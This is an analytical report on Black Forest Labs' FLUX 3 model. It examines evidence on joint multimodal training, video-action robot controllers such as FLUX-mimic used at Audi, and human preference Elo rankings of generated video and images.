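These are the most thorough measurements available, and they offer little support for the claim that audio improves pictures. However, they are not a fair test of whether sounds such as a thud can help. The recordings were speech, and the training data matched sounds with text but not with images, so the network had no chance to connect an impact with its sound.

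*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from Meta and the University of Oxford, is closer to FLUX 3 in that its networks generate images by flow matching while predicting text one token at a time. Adding up to 200 billion tokens of text to a fixed 50 billion tokens of images steadily improved the generated images, even those made without a prompt. Adding image generation did not clearly improve performance on text or on questions about images.

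The paper connects the benefit of text with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, but one of its own experiments suggests a different explanation. Text made of single letters, each repeated a few times, improved the images more than real web text did. Similarly, pictures of one solid colour improved the network's predictions of text, while natural photographs and video made them worse. Since repeated letters contain no facts about how objects look and solid colours contain none about language, adding a modality can evidently improve training without any shared knowledge of the world. A gain from joint training is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned such knowledge.

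### How many weights to share

The same study tested which weights the modalities should share. Besides attention, each transformer layer has a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The researchers compared each design with networks trained on one modality, again using solid colours and repeated letters as the added data. Perplexity measures how uncertain a network is about the next piece of text. Lower values are better in both columns.

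| Weights | Change in text perplexity | Change in image error |
|---|---|---|
| All shared | +0.272 | +0.0537 |
| Shared attention, separate feed-forward blocks | -0.211 | -0.0168 |
| Both separate | -0.045 | -0.0064 |

Sharing everything between modalities was worse than training them separately. The best design shared only the part that lets modalities exchange information. It is less certain how far this holds with realistic data in both modalities, since simple data leaves more room for benefit.

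*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), another Meta study, also found gains from giving text and images separate parameters. Replacing each shared feed-forward block with one for text and one for images lowered perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13 and raised a score for how well pictures match detailed prompts from 0.45 to 0.47. Each token still used 1.5 billion parameters, but the whole network grew to 2.3 billion, so part of the gain may be due to its size. A mixture of experts did better still. When the routing of tokens to experts was learned, most experts specialised in text or images, with more experts serving both in the later layers.

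Tong and colleagues' data experiments are more favourable to joint training. Adding silent video did not harm text prediction, and a network trained on 520 billion tokens each of video and text predicted web text slightly better than one trained on the text alone. Adding image captions did some harm, which they attribute to captions being unlike ordinary prose.

They also tested a world model, as LeCun, one of the paper's co-authors, uses the term. The network received four frames from a moving robot's camera and a movement, and predicted the next view. The researchers then used these predictions to choose a route. A network trained on 50 billion tokens of robot recordings and 50 billion of general video chose better routes than one trained on 100 billion tokens of robot recordings, so general video helped more than additional examples of the task itself. This result is among the strongest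 support in this literature for the company's wider argument, although the video had no sound.

Sharing a network between modalities can also be worthwhile without improving any of them. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) compared networks that process images and text together from the first layer with networks that send images through a separate encoder first. Both kinds reached the same error with the same compute, but the networks without a separate encoder needed fewer parameters.

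### How far the results carry over to FLUX 3

FLUX 3 avoids the conflict that most of these studies measured, because its shared network does not predict text. Images and video, at least, probably compete less than images and text do, since a frame of video is an image. The findings on text will matter more if Black Forest Labs adds language prediction to the shared network, as it plans to.

Competition between modalities should weaken in larger networks, which have more capacity, as it did for speech and text. This favours the company, but sound should also become less useful as a hint as the amount of video grows. In Wu and colleagues' results, the overall gain in plausibility was 2.1 per cent with the small collection and 0.7 per cent with the large one. The two collections also differ in content, so this is only weak evidence of a trend. Their larger collection came to about 148 hours,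 while FLUX 3 trained on tens of millions of hours.

The mix of modalities in FLUX 3's training makes serious harm to video unlikely. If Khandelwal and colleagues' estimate for images held for video, a modality with 95 per cent of the training would lose about 4 per cent of its effective parameters to the others. Audio is at greater risk because it has a tiny share of the tokens and was the modality most harmed by sharing. Giving audio errors more weight or using separate feed-forward blocks could protect it.

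The evidence is strongest for images improving video. There is little evidence that sound improves video, and most of it concerns scenes where things come into contact. The company's claim that sound helps Image Klein produce better still images has the weakest support. None of the studies here tested it directly, and in Wu and colleagues' larger experiment, adding sound made the frames slightly worse overall.

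## Robot control as a test of what the model has learned

In the large training run described in its companion post, Black Forest Labs taught FLUX 3 to predict robot actions as well as generate video. Human ratings of clips made from text or a starting image fell by up to 10 per cent after the company added actions, then returned to their former level after 3,500 more training steps. The company takes this as a sign that actions are one more view of a reality the model had already learned.

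The run shows that the network could handle actions without a lasting loss in video quality. It does not show that actions helped the video, because the ratings only returned to their old level. The post also doesn't mention a second copy trained for the same 3,500 steps without actions. If such a copy would have improved, then adding actions left video quality slightly lower than it would otherwise have been. The ratings may have recovered simply because an action is only a handful of numbers, which takes up little capacity, and because new input and output layers tend to disturb a trained network only until they settle, whatever kind of data they handle.

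In September, Black Forest Labs wrote that it had pretrained the backbone on video, images and audio and then adapted it through joint training on video and actions. Actions therefore came after the other modalities, despite the wording of the press release, so robot control is a fair test of whether features from the first three modalities are useful for a fourth.

### How a video model can control a robot

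Many recent robot controllers are vision-language-action models, which are networks trained first on images and text and then on demonstrations, recordings of a person steering the robot through a task. Before the demonstrations, the network can already recognise a carrot and interpret an instruction to put it on a plate. But it has mostly trained on still pictures, so it has to learn how things move, bend and slip from the demonstrations, which are slow and expensive to record. A video-action model starts from a video generator instead.

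Pai, Achenbach and colleagues (2025), in *mimic-video*, introduced the term in December 2025 and presented the work at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2026. Several of them worked at mimic robotics, the Zurich company that later built a controller on FLUX 3. Their video generator was Cosmos-Predict2, an open model from NVIDIA with 2 billion parameters. To choose the robot's next movements, the system goes through four steps:

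1. The video model receives five recent camera frames, the written instruction, and noise in place of the future frames.
2. It removes some of that noise, or none.
3. The system takes the features from one of the model's intermediate layers.
4. The action decoder, a small flow model, receives those features and the current position of the robot's joints, and turns a second block of noise into a short sequence of movements.

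The video model predicts how the scene will look while the robot does the task, and this prediction serves as the plan. The decoder then computes which movements would produce that scene, a problem called inverse dynamics. This is much easier than deciding what to do, because if the plan shows the hand five centimetres further left, there are few sensible ways to get it there.

In one of the simulators, the system did best on average when the video model removed no noise at all. It seems odd that features computed from pure noise could contain a plan, but the flow formula explains it. The velocity is x_1 - x_0, where x_1 is the noise and x_0 the compressed future frames. At t = 1 the best possible estimate is therefore

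velocity = x_1 - (average of x_0, given the past frames and the instruction)

The network already receives x_1, so it only has to compute the average of the likely futures. As an image, that average would be blurry, but it would still show the arm's rough path. Pai and colleagues suspect that further denoising adds errors not found in the decoder's training data. The result is convenient because a single pass through the video model is enough.

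Pai and colleagues also measured how much of the difficulty lies in prediction. They replaced the model's own forecast with features computed from the true future frames of a successful attempt. The decoder then succeeded almost every time, even with a video model that had no extra training on robot footage. They conclude that control effectively reduces to visual prediction. However, the true frames in effect give the decoder the answer. The result shows that the features preserve the movement in a video, which is necessary for control, but the test doesn't measure whether the model can predict that movement.

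### Video against images and text as a starting point

Pai and colleagues also came close to running the frozen-backbone test proposed earlier. They put identical decoders on Cosmos-Predict2 and on PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on images and text, and used the same robot datasets for both. They first adapted Cosmos-Predict2 to robot data using only video, and PaliGemma using recorded actions. Then they trained the decoders separately.

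The tests used two simulators, SIMPLER and LIBERO. Self-Flow was also tested in SIMPLER, but with a different robot arm. LIBERO supplies 50 demonstrations for each task. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Task | Image-text backbone | Video backbone |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER: carrot onto plate | 25.0 | 37.5 |
| SIMPLER: spoon onto towel | 29.2 | 37.5 |
| SIMPLER: stacking blocks | 20.8 | 12.5 |
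| SIMPLER: moving an eggplant | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| LIBERO: average of three groups | 85.9 | 93.9 |

The SIMPLER scores are all multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests 24 attempts per task. If so, the video backbone succeeded in 45 of 96 attempts and the other backbone in 34, a modest lead that depends heavily on the eggplant task. Choosing the best noise level for each task raised the video backbone's average from 46.9 to 56.3 per cent, but the higher figure is inflated because the levels were chosen using the test tasks. On LIBERO, the vision-language-action model OpenVLA-OFT scored 96.9 per cent, higher than either backbone, after earlier training on data from other robots.

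In the best-known result, the decoder on the video backbone matched the other decoder's highest score on LIBERO with a tenth of the demonstrations, about five per task instead of 50. With a single demonstration per task, it still succeeded 77 per cent of the time. These counts cover the decoder's training data and exclude the robot footage already used to train the video model.

On real robots, Pai and colleagues compared mimic-video only with small policies (programs that choose a robot's movements), each trained on one task. The robot had two arms and human-like hands with 16 degrees of freedom each. mimic-video succeeded in 72 per cent of attempts at a packing task and 93 per cent at handing over a package, compared with 42.6 and 74.1 per cent for the better of the small policies. mimic-video used one fixed camera, while that policy also had cameras on the wrists. mimic-video's decoder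 trained on about 1.5 hours of demonstrations for one task and 2.25 hours for the other, but the researchers had first adapted the video model on 200 hours of footage.

### FLUX-mimic

For FLUX-mimic, mimic robotics replaced Cosmos-Predict2 with an early version of FLUX 3. Researchers from mimic and the carmaker BMW published the details in November: Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation*, describe two main changes from mimic-video. The decoder now has as many layers as the backbone, and each of its layers draws on the features of the corresponding backbone layer, where mimic-video's decoder used only one. And the backbone no longer stays fixed. During the last stage of training, the two parts learn together from

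L = L_action + L_video

where both terms are ordinary flow-matching losses. The robot's recordings thus train the decoder to reproduce the operator's movements while the backbone continues to predict the footage.

The backbone processes five past frames in one pass. The decoder then produces 20 actions at a rate of 15 per second, and the robot carries out the first eight, about half a second of movement. The system never renders a video. According to Black Forest Labs, the backbone's pass takes less than 80 milliseconds on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, and the full system reacts in 101 milliseconds. mimic's software computes the next movements while the arm is still carrying out the previous ones, so the arm does not have to pause. If the robot had to wait for a finished video made in 50 steps of 80 milliseconds, each plan would take four seconds, and a slipping part would fall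 before the robot could respond.

### The kitting test in July and in November

The headline result at launch came from kitting soft parts, which means sorting them into the slots of a tray ready for assembly. This is hard to automate because soft parts change shape when handled. *FLUX 3: from video generation to robot control* (Air Street Press, 2026) reported mimic's figures for the task. FLUX-mimic succeeded 95 per cent of the time, without extra training on that one task. π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the American company Physical Intelligence, reached 55 per cent after training on the same mix of data, and a policy specialised on the task reached 70 per cent.

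Air Street is an investor in Black Forest Labs, but the 95 per cent figure comes from mimic. All About Industries' *ETH Spin-Off Brings AI-Assisted Fine Motor Skills to Audi Production*, based on a press release, also attributes the figure to mimic. The chart in the companion post shows results from 20 autonomous trials per model. If each trial was scored as either a success or a failure, the models succeeded in 19, 11 and 14 of their 20 trials.

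The November paper reports fuller results, from four car-assembly tasks on two arms with human-like hands. In its kitting task, the robot picks foam covers from a bin and lays them in a row of slots, yellow side down. Each single-task policy in the table is a separate controller for one task, built on the image encoder CLIP. Each entry is the number of successes.

| Task | Attempts per model | Single-task policies | π0.5 | FLUX-mimic |
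|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mounting a control unit on a bracket | 20 | 10 | 0 | 17 |
| Inserting a control unit into a fixture | 20 | 7 | 6 | 17 |
| Kitting foam covers | 20 | 14 | 15 | 20 |
| Clipping a cable to a door panel | 18 | 10 | 1 | 11 |

FLUX-mimic did best on every task, by a wide margin on the two with control units and by a single success on the cable task. π0.5 did better at kitting than it had in July, so its gap to FLUX-mimic on that task shrank from 40 points to 25.

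But on a second robot, with simple two-finger grippers, FLUX-mimic did no better than π0.5, and each succeeded in 24 of 40 attempts. FLUX-mimic mounted the control unit in 10 of 20 attempts and inserted it in 14 of 20, while π0.5 succeeded in 12 of 20 at each task. Chisari and colleagues point out that π0.5 learned mainly from robots with grippers and may have transferred badly to hands. The single-task policies support this explanation, because they had no video training either and still beat π0.5 with hands, by 41 successes to 22. Much of FLUX-mimic's lead over π0.5 in the table may therefore be due more to π0.5's poor transfer to hands than to FLUX-mimic's video training.

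The two models also started from different data. The pretraining data for FLUX-mimic's backbone included all 296 hours of industrial work that mimic and BMW had recorded, which covered 31 tasks, including the four test tasks. People wearing cameras filmed 77 of those hours. π0.5's published pretraining mix contains no industrial tasks, and the researchers fine-tuned the model only on the test tasks. They could have narrowed this difference by first training π0.5 on the 20 tasks for which they had recorded robot actions.

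### How many demonstrations a task takes

Factories care more about how much demonstration data a system needs than about its final score, since each new part or fixture requires new demonstrations. Chisari and colleagues trained FLUX-mimic, a single-task policy and π0.5 on the foam covers alone, using between 1 and 32 hours of demonstrations, and gave each trained model 40 attempts. With one hour of demonstrations, FLUX-mimic succeeded 18 times, the single-task policy three times and π0.5 once. FLUX-mimic succeeded 31 times with two hours and 38 times with eight.

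With all 32 hours of demonstrations, FLUX-mimic succeeded in 37 of 40 trials, π0.5 in 33 and the single-task policy in 28. A lead of four in 40 could easily be chance, so the two large models may be about equally good at this task when they have plenty of data. But FLUX-mimic needed less data to reach that level. It fell just short of π0.5's 32-hour score with two hours of demonstrations and exceeded it with eight, so it needed between 4 and 16 times less data to match it. The tenfold saving that Pai and colleagues found in simulation falls within that range.

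mimic's own launch claim went further. Robotics 24/7's *mimic robotics introduces FLUX-mimic, bringing frontier Video-Action Models to Audi factory floor* (2026) reports the company as saying that an easy enough task might take as little as 30 minutes of robot data, where earlier approaches needed 30 hours or more. The foam covers do not seem to be such a task, because after a full hour the robot still failed more than half the time.

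The "one hour" counts only recordings with actions. The backbone had already trained on video of the foam covers, including the hours that the researchers withheld from the decoder. A customer with a new part would have no such footage. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?* (2026) notes that the study leaves open how much practice the model would need for a job it had never seen. The amount might still be small, since people wearing cameras can film a new task without a robot. But the experiment does not separate the benefit of general video from that of footage of the tested task.

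A further experiment in the same paper tested whether the video loss matters in the last stage of training. Chisari and colleagues trained two versions from the same backbone on all the data, one with L_video and one with the action loss alone. The first succeeded in all 20 attempts at kitting and the second in 13 of 20. If the two versions were equally good, all seven failures would occur in the same version only about once in 120 such experiments. They cite a similar pattern in another system, Fast-WAM, whose performance dropped more when its developers removed video prediction from training than when they skipped it during operation.

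The action-only version's 13 successes were also slightly fewer than the 15 for π0.5 and the 14 for the single-task policy on the same task. So a backbone trained on an enormous amount of video gave no visible advantage when the researchers fine-tuned it on actions alone. Perhaps this fine-tuning overwrote the features that made the backbone useful, while training with the video loss protected them.

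### The frozen backbone

When the backbone's weights are frozen, the decoder can use only what the backbone's features already contain. Black Forest Labs says that FLUX-mimic's decoder outperformed earlier vision-language-action models even on a completely frozen backbone, a setting in which those models failed. Air Street Press more cautiously calls the frozen version "competitive" and reports that π0.5's decoder never completed the task.

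This is the robot result most directly relevant to the company's argument, because most of what the system can tell from the camera images must come from the backbone's earlier training. Success is also good evidence that a small decoder can use FLUX 3's features.

The evidence is thin, though. It comes from one kitting task, and Chisari and colleagues did not repeat the comparison in November, when they updated the backbone in every version of FLUX-mimic they tested.

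π0.5's complete failure also needs some care. In the LIBERO experiment, the decoder on the image-text backbone trained separately from its backbone too, and it succeeded 86 per cent of the time. Pai and colleagues had already adapted that backbone to the robot's actions, however. π0.5 came from training on other robots, mostly with grippers. If mimic used its human-like hands in July, as it did for kitting in November, π0.5's frozen features may simply have been a poor fit for the robot. A better comparison would first adapt both backbones to footage of the same hands and then freeze them.

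### What the robot results can say about joint training

Even if the frozen features are as good as the company reports, the experiment cannot show that training on images, video and sound together made them so. FLUX-mimic's decoder takes features from the part of FLUX 3 that predicts video, along with the positions of the robot's joints. The November paper lists cameras but no microphones among the robots' sensors. Audio could have helped only indirectly, by shaping weights that FLUX 3 also uses to predict video.

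Nobody has published the experiment with a backbone trained without audio or without still images. The closest comparison is mimic-video, whose backbone generates video without sound and which still needed only a tenth of the demonstrations. So the main advantage of video-action models does not depend on audio. Sound might help further, particularly in tasks such as snapping a part into a fixture, where a click marks contact.

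Another explanation is the manipulation footage in FLUX 3's training data, which the company included with robot control in mind. A network trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of this footage may have learned how hands and parts typically move together. That would be valuable to a factory, but it is narrower than a general understanding of the physical world. To separate the possible causes, researchers would have to train several copies of the backbone, each without the audio, the photographs or the manipulation footage, then freeze each copy and put the same decoder on top.

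Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Flex-π* that the compressed video in most video-based robot controllers serves to reconstruct pixels and gives no explicit signal about three-dimensional shape or the identity of objects. Their 6-billion-parameter model predicts both, along with video and actions. On precise two-armed tasks, they report success rates up to two to six times those of the strongest alternatives. This supports the idea that predicting several kinds of information about a scene is better than predicting one. But shape and object identity are obviously useful for grasping, and the work starts from the premise that ordinary video prediction leaves something out.

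Black Forest Labs also points out that the robot corrects itself and tries again after missing a grasp. The company reasons that a recovery nobody demonstrated must come from a model that has already learned how the world behaves. But there may be a simpler explanation. After a missed grasp, the camera shows an empty hand above a part, much as it does before any grasp. A controller that chooses new movements about twice a second can respond to that image as usual, without any record of the failure or its cause. The demonstrations may well contain recoveries too, since human operators also miss sometimes. A better test would create situations that look different from anything in the recordings, such as a part jammed halfway into its slot.

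The mimic-video design also falls short of a world model in LeCun's sense because, as Pai and colleagues state, its video models do not take actions as an input. A robot controlled this way can do its task well but cannot predict what would happen if it pushed harder.

### A larger test with FLUX 3 Action

A few dozen trials per task leave a lot of room for luck. Black Forest Labs ran its open-weight controller, FLUX 3 Action, on a far larger benchmark, RoboLab-120, which NVIDIA hosts. It has 120 simulated tasks with ten attempts at each, according to Le Fil IA's *Black Forest Labs lance FLUX 3 Action* (2026). FLUX 3 Action predicts video and actions together, so this report counts it as a video-action model, though the company calls the design a world action model. The scores below are for five open systems from a Black Forest Labs table that also includes closed ones.

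| Model | Type | Parameters | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Action | Video-action | 7 billion | 42.9% |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | Video-action | 16 billion | 36.8% |
| π0.5 | Vision-language-action | 3.3 billion | 28.0% |
| DreamZero | Video-action | 14 billion | 25.7% |
| Cosmos 3 Edge | Video-action | 4 billion | 22.9% |

FLUX 3 Action's 6-point lead over Cosmos 3 Nano is unlikely to be luck, since each model made 1,200 attempts, and FLUX 3 Action has less than half the parameters. But the type of model does not determine the ranking. Two video-action models scored below π0.5, even though both are larger, and BiMind, a closed vision-language-action system, reached 33.3 per cent. The models also differ in training data and fine-tuning, and Black Forest Labs writes that in robotics the fine-tuning recipe is just as important as the weights.

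Video prediction used to make such controllers slow. On an Nvidia B200, a data-centre chip, Cosmos 3 Nano needs 0.150 seconds of computing for each second of robot movement, while π0.5 needs 0.032. The more accurate version of FLUX 3 Action needs 0.048, and a faster version with 37.9 per cent success needs 0.015. This measure favours models that plan far ahead, because it divides the computing time for one prediction by the length of the movement it covers. A robot that has to react to surprises depends on the time per prediction. FLUX 3 Action can plan 2.13 seconds at a time and π0.5 one second, so a single prediction takes the more accurate version about 0.10 seconds, against 0.03 for π0.5.

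Le Fil IA, a French news site written by AI agents, reports that Positronic Robotics also ran a small blind test on a real arm, with 30 attempts per model. FLUX 3 Action succeeded 28 times, Cosmos 3 Nano 27 times and π0.5 13 times. If the figures are right, both video-action models were clearly better than π0.5 and effectively tied with each other, although the article presents the result as confirmation of FLUX 3 Action's lead.

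Other video companies are also adapting their models for robot control. Runway built *Praxis-1*, an open-weight controller, from its own video pretraining. If several generators with different training mixtures turn out to be good starting points for robots, the most likely common cause is the video training.

### The work at Audi

According to the companion post, mimic has deployed FLUX-mimic in factories for tasks ranging from sorting parts into trays to handling seals and cables. Audi is the named customer. Christoph Schneider of the Audi Production Lab says that the carmaker has been "testing and deploying" the system, and that the robots have done work with soft parts that was beyond conventional robotics. A photograph in All About Industries shows the robot working on car doors. Such tasks have stayed manual mainly because it would cost too much to reprogram a conventional robot for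 each of Audi's many variants.

Neither company has published how many robots are running, how many parts they handle per hour or how often a worker has to step in. "Deploying" could mean anything from a supervised lab trial to a station on the production line. mimic's co-founder Stephan-Daniel Gravert told Robotics 24/7 that the company wants to use the partnership to prove that FLUX-mimic can meet the demands of real production lines, which suggests that it had not yet proved this in July.

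The November experiments also took place off the production line. Chisari and colleagues used real car parts, but in a dedicated cell with uniform lighting and a plain, unchanging background, and they stopped an attempt after the robot had been stuck for 30 seconds. On a production line, a robot that handles one part a minute and succeeds 95 per cent of the time would fail about three times an hour. If a worker has to correct each failure, Audi may save little by automating the job.

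## Human preference ratings of FLUX 3's video and images

Developers mostly judge generated video and images by asking people which of two results they prefer, because there is no clear outcome to check. A robot trial has one, since the part either ends up in its slot or doesn't. A rater sees what two models made from the same prompt, without knowing which model made which, and picks one. A model's preference share against the other is its share of these votes.

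An Elo rating, a system that comes from chess, combines the votes from many pairs of models into one score per model. If one model scores d points more than another, it should win this share of the votes:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(-d/400))

Solving for the gap gives

d = 400 × log10(p / (1 - p))

For a share of 52 per cent, p / (1 - p) is 0.52 / 0.48, or about 1.083. The base-10 logarithm of that is 0.035, and multiplying by 400 gives a gap of about 14 points. A share of 69 per cent gives a gap of 139 points, and 77 per cent gives 210. Scores can only be compared within a list, because each list has its own zero point. A score of 1,135 on one list can be better than 1,456 on another.

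Public rankings rarely have enough votes on every possible pair of generators, so they estimate all the scores together. Artificial Analysis, in *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, uses a Bradley-Terry model, which finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. It can therefore estimate the gap between two generators that were never compared directly, as long as both were compared with some of the same others. The method assumes that one number is enough to describe a generator, so one that is excellent at faces and poor at lettering gets a score somewhere in between.

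### When a small lead is a tie

Suppose 1,000 votes split 520 to 480. The standard error of the winner's share is

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 1,000) = 0.016

and the 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 48.9 to 55.1 per cent. In Elo terms, the winner could be anywhere from 8 points behind to 36 points ahead. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven in about one test out of five. If the share stayed at exactly 52 per cent, it would take about 2,400 votes for the interval to exclude a tie.

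This calculation treats the votes as independent, which they usually aren't. If the 1,000 votes came from 100 prompts with ten votes each, and votes on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.2, they would be only as informative as about 360 independent votes. The interval would then be 5 percentage points each way instead of 3. Artificial Analysis similarly warns that its own intervals may be slightly too narrow for this reason.

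### The company's own video tests

For the July launch, Black Forest Labs compared FLUX 3 with eight rivals on ten-second 720p clips with sound, generated from text prompts. The company called the results preliminary and did not publish the number of votes. The table converts its preference shares to Elo gaps. Four of the rivals also have scores on Arena (2026), a website where people vote on pairs of AI outputs, and the last column gives the shares implied by the scores there on 1 December.

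| Rival | Preferred FLUX 3, company test | Elo gap | Implied by Arena's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luma Ray 3.2 | 93% | 449 | |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 77% | 210 | |
| Grok Imagine Video | up to 69% | 139 | 66% |
| Kling 3 Pro | 60% | 70 | |
| HappyHorse 1.0 | 59% | 63 | 54% |
| HappyHorse 1.1 | 57% | 49 | |
| Seedance 2.0 | 52% | 14 | 47% |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 52% | 14 | 42% |

FLUX 3 does worse against all four models on Arena than in Black Forest Labs' tests, and it loses to the two it had beaten most narrowly. The Grok figure applies only if Black Forest Labs tested the older version of that model. The newer Grok Imagine Video 1.5 scores 31 points higher than FLUX 3 on Arena.

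Different prompts and raters probably explain the difference. A developer that tests its model on its own prompts for months tends to end up with one that does well on them, even unintentionally. An earlier version of FLUX 3 doesn't explain the difference, because the company says the video model improved between July and its general release. The large wins are more reliable evidence than the small ones, because with any plausible number of votes, chance alone wouldn't give one of two equally preferred models 77 or 93 per cent. But Black Forest Labs doesn't say whether every rival's clips had sound, and raters may well mark down a silent clip.

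In August Black Forest Labs replaced the individual comparisons with an Elo chart comparing every model with every other. The company wrote that FLUX 3 scored 1,135 in text-to-video, ahead of all its rivals "by a solid margin". In image-to-video, where the model animates a starting picture, the company reported that FLUX 3 tied with ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and beat the rest. 凤凰网's *FLUX 3视频AI生成模型上线* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, gives FLUX 3's image-to-video score as 1,051 and puts it above Seedance 2.0. If the chart shows a small lead, it was fair to call the result a tie, but the company's post also describes FLUX 3 as the preferred model for both tasks.

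### The public rankings

FLUX 3 Video ranks 12th of 51 models in Arena's text-to-video ratings, with 1,456 points. The leader, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, has 1,541, so voters should prefer Gemini to FLUX 3 about 62 per cent of the time. FLUX 3's exact rank matters little, because only two points separate ninth from 12th. It also ranks 12th in image-to-video, with 1,451 points against 1,510 for the same leader.

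FLUX 3 scored higher at first. An unsigned news item from August, *Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 Video Model Ranks #2 on Text-to-Video Arena*, reported a score of 1,496, 16 points behind the original Gemini Omni Flash. If that is right, FLUX 3 has since lost 40 points while that rival's score has hardly changed, so newer competitors explain only part of the fall. Early scores are based on fewer votes and can shift considerably. Alibaba's Wan 3.0 also fell. According to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), it entered Arena's video ranking in the top three in early September, and by December it was eighth in text-to-video and sixth in image-to-video.

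Artificial Analysis selects its raters more carefully than an open website can. In the latest version of its tests, raters listen with headphones and can vote only after each clip has played for at least eight seconds. About one comparison in five is a check with an obvious answer, and the company discards every vote from a session that fails these checks. The following rows come from its *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* ranking of image-to-video models with sound, as of 26 October.

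| Place | Model | Elo | 95% interval | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MiniMax H3 | 1,140 | 1,124 to 1,156 | 4,209 |
| 2 | FLUX 3 Max | 1,138 | 1,123 to 1,153 | 5,054 |
| 6 | MiniMax H3 Max | 1,125 | 1,108 to 1,142 | 3,476 |
| 7 | Seedance 2.0 | 1,121 | 1,103 to 1,139 | 2,799 |
| 8 | FLUX 3 | 1,086 | 1,070 to 1,102 | 4,170 |
| 9 | Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | 1,067 | 1,050 to 1,084 | 3,463 |

The top seven models are within 19 points of one another, and their intervals overlap so much that their order could easily change. Artificial Analysis estimates that FLUX 3 Max ranks between first and sixth. The ordinary FLUX 3 is clearly eighth, below that group and above the next. It trails Seedance 2.0 by 35 points there and by 28 on Arena. Both gaps imply that people prefer Seedance in about 55 per cent of comparisons, so the tie that Black Forest Labs found in August slightly overstated FLUX 3's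 performance.

### What FLUX 3 Max gained from post-training

FLUX 3 Max is a version of FLUX 3 that fal, a company that hosts AI models for developers, improved through post-training, which is further training after the main run, often on selected examples or people's past preferences. Max leads FLUX 3 by 52 points, which means that raters should prefer it about 57 per cent of the time. Since Max started from FLUX 3, both versions share whatever the backbone learned from images, video and sound together, so the 52 points must come from later changes.

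The gap is nearly three times the gap between first and seventh place. A company could therefore move from the middle of the ranking to the top without changing how it trained its backbone, and a company with an excellent backbone could rank below its rivals because its post-training was weaker.

Post-training doesn't always raise a model's score. fal had earlier post-trained MiniMax H3 and reported that the result, H3 Max, came first in its own preference tests for overall quality, prompt understanding and aesthetics. With Artificial Analysis' raters, H3 Max scored 15 points less than the original, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is another case in which a developer's own raters rated its model more favorably than outside raters did. H3 Max is much faster than the original, however, and fal says it generates a five-second video in under three seconds.

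### Image Klein and the predicted benefit for pictures

Image Klein is Black Forest Labs' main example of how training on video and sound can improve still images. In the company's internal tests, it scored 91 Elo points higher than FLUX.2 klein 9B at generating images from text and 70 points higher at editing them. Those gaps correspond to its output being preferred about 63 and 60 per cent of the time. Image Klein has 38 per cent fewer parameters, so the improvement did not come from a larger image network.

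The company also ranked Klein first among the open models it tested, ahead of Qwen-Image 2.1 (7 billion parameters) and Krea 2 (12.9 billion). Klein rated above two closed models as well, Ideogram V4.5 and the company's own FLUX.2 [pro].

These are good results for a small model, but joint training is only one of several possible causes. Self-Flow is another, since it also improves networks trained only on images. The two Kleins also use different text encoders, and Black Forest Labs had about nine months between the releases to improve its image collection and captions.

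Prompt upsampling, in which a language model expands a short request into a detailed description before the image model receives it, may also have helped. Black Forest Labs offers upsampling with Klein through its API and includes the added time in its speed measurements. If the raters saw images made this way, part of their preference could reflect better prompts.

The Elo gap is also an average over all kinds of images. If training on video and sound caused it, the gap should be largest for scenes where motion and contact determine what looks right, such as a dancer in mid-leap or a glass hitting the floor, and close to zero for a poster with a slogan. An equal gap on both would suggest that the cause was better data or a better text encoder.

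FLUX.2 klein 9B has 1,015 points from 5,934 votes on an outside ranking, Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard*. If the 70-point editing gain were the same among those voters, Image Klein would score about 1,085.

### From FLUX 3 Image to FLUX 3.1 Image

The full-size image model from the first FLUX 3 generation did less well. When Black Forest Labs introduced FLUX 3.1 Image in December, it said that the new model had moved up 14 places from FLUX 3 Image in third-party Elo rankings, so FLUX 3 Image can have ranked no higher than 15th. The company's charts use scores from Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's models held the top three places in a version of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* whose newest models date from September.

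FLUX 3 Image's low rank doesn't rule out a benefit from joint training, because the model might have ranked even lower without it. But any benefit for still images was too small to make up for the higher-ranked models' advantages.

A climb of fourteen places can also mean a large improvement or a tiny one. In the image-editing ranking, only 15 points separate 33rd place from 41st, which means people would prefer the higher-ranked model about 52 per cent of the time. The top four models in the text-to-image ranking span 42 points. Without the two scores, readers can tell little from the climb about how many more people would choose a picture from 3.1.

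The releases were about two months apart. Black Forest Labs describes FLUX 3.1 mainly as a faster model with better control. It makes a one-megapixel image in about three seconds, and customers can choose between a fast mode and a more careful one. They can also paint a mask over the area they want to change, and the model leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The company trained it to stay faithful to reference images and to make precise edits.

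All of this work is on images. Joint training could explain FLUX 3.1's higher rank only if the model came from a newer backbone with more or better joint training, which the company does not claim when describing the improvements. If both models came from the same backbone, both benefit from its joint training, and the difference between them must come from later training or from how the company runs the model. FLUX 3 Max shows that such changes can have a large effect on video, so a similar effect on images would not be surprising.

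### Why a preference doesn't explain itself

The ratings are good evidence that people like FLUX 3's output. Thousands of votes from outside raters placed it among the better video models available, and its post-trained version among the best. These ratings may be enough for a customer choosing a generator.

The reasons for a preference are harder to determine, because the models differ in data, size, compute and post-training as well as in design. LTX-2, for example, links separate networks for video and sound, and in June its Pro version ranked 22nd of 23 models in Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. This ranking doesn't prove that linked networks are worse than fully shared ones, because LTX-2 was an older open-weight model competing with larger commercial projects. Many of the models above it also have undisclosed designs, and some of them may link separate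 networks too.

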